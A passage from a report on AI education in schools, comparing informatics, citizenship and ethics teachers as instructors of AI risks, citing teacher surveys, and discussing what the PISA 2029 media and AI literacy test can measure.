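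The training that exists is often about using AI. The American Federation of Teachers, a large union, plans with major AI developers to train 400,000 teachers to use AI in the classroom, according to a photo caption in *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* (Vilcarino, 2026). Teachers who use chatbots every day to plan lessons will see the chatbots make errors, which is helpful, but they are less likely to learn much about biased hiring software or cloned voices this way.

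Stanford HAI counted only five states that have set aside money for professional development in AI education, and found no state standards for programmes that train teachers in AI. Poorer schools may be further behind. An earlier RAND report, cited by Education Week (2025), found that 13% of principals in the highest-poverty schools had received guidance on AI, compared with about a quarter of those in lower-poverty schools.

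In the Ipsos survey, 78% of teachers agreed that responsible use of AI should be part of the curriculum, though "responsible use" covers only some of the six risk types. The survey also found that 65% thought AI was hurting pupils' ability to form real-life relationships.

### Informatics, citizenship or ethics teachers

The survey figures above combine teachers of all subjects, so they don't show which subject's teachers would teach AI risks best. The only figure for a single subject comes from AI Viewer's *Global AI Adoption in Schools* (2026), which reports that fewer than half of computer science teachers feel equipped to teach AI. It is a brief second-hand summary and should carry little weight. If the figure is right, the 83% in Morning Consult's survey looks too high, unless educators think AI literacy requires much less knowledge than teaching AI does.

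The argument for having informatics teachers give these lessons is that they can explain what causes errors and bias, and can have pupils fix a faulty model as well as watch it fail. But these teachers are scarce in South Korea, and in most American states they teach only a minority of high-school pupils. Their training may also have left out ethics. Kim Hyun-chul, a computer science professor at Korea University, told Moon that teacher training must include AI ethics and literacy as well as coding.

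Citizenship teachers are used to asking who has power over whom and how the law limits that power. This approach would suit lessons on surveillance and jobs. It would also suit lessons on loss of human control over AI, which include the questions of who may build very capable systems and who could order a halt. In England, citizenship teachers already teach every secondary pupil in schools that follow the national curriculum, including those who give up computing. But they would need a reliable account of how the technology works, and most would have to get it from a colleague or a prepared lesson.

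Ethics teachers are best placed to teach questions of responsibility and how chatbots can affect friendship or independent thought. Some of them have a head start, because South Korea's moral education elective already covers AI at length. But a lesson spent entirely on ethical dilemmas may leave pupils no better at checking whether a chatbot invented a source.

None of the three can cover everything well, and the best choice also depends on which teachers pupils have. Where informatics is compulsory and has specialist teachers, it makes sense for them to teach errors and bias first, and for citizenship or ethics teachers to cover the consequences afterwards. In Florida, where at most about 8% of pupils take high-school computer science, that plan would miss nearly all pupils. An English or history teacher with good materials and a day's training would do more good there, even if the explanation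 of machine learning was simpler. Langreo reports that some American districts already teach AI literacy in existing technology or media literacy classes, while others create separate courses.

### What the PISA 2029 test can measure

All of the surveys depend on what people remember or believe about themselves. Langreo and Baker also cover a late-2025 survey of 3,000 American teens by the non-profit Britebound, in which 63% said they had a strong understanding of AI, although less than half thought their school was teaching them enough about it. PISA's 2029 test of media and AI literacy should show how far such confidence is justified. The OECD plans to have 15-year-olds use search, social media and AI tools in a simulated online environment, so it can observe whether they check a doubtful claim instead of asking them whether they usually do.

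That makes the test well suited to covering errors, misinformation and perhaps deepfakes. It is much less suited to covering dependence on chatbots, because a pupil may recognise a manipulative chatbot in a 30-minute task and still talk to one every night. The test is unlikely to cover loss of human control, given that the OECD and European Union's competence framework has no classroom activity on it.

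PISA also can't show where pupils learned what they know. A high score might come from school, parents or years of using chatbots, and countries differ in all three. Researchers could compare pupils who report AI lessons with those who don't, but schools that offer such lessons may differ in other ways. The American surveys also show how unreliable reports of lessons can be.

The timing of PISA 2029 will make some curricula hard to judge. England and Finland are both due to introduce new curricula in 2028, so their 15-year-olds will have followed them for only about a year. South Korea's 15-year-olds will have spent all of middle school on the 2022 curriculum, so their results will be a fairer test of it. PISA will not test pupils who were 15 in 2026, because they will be 18 by 2029.
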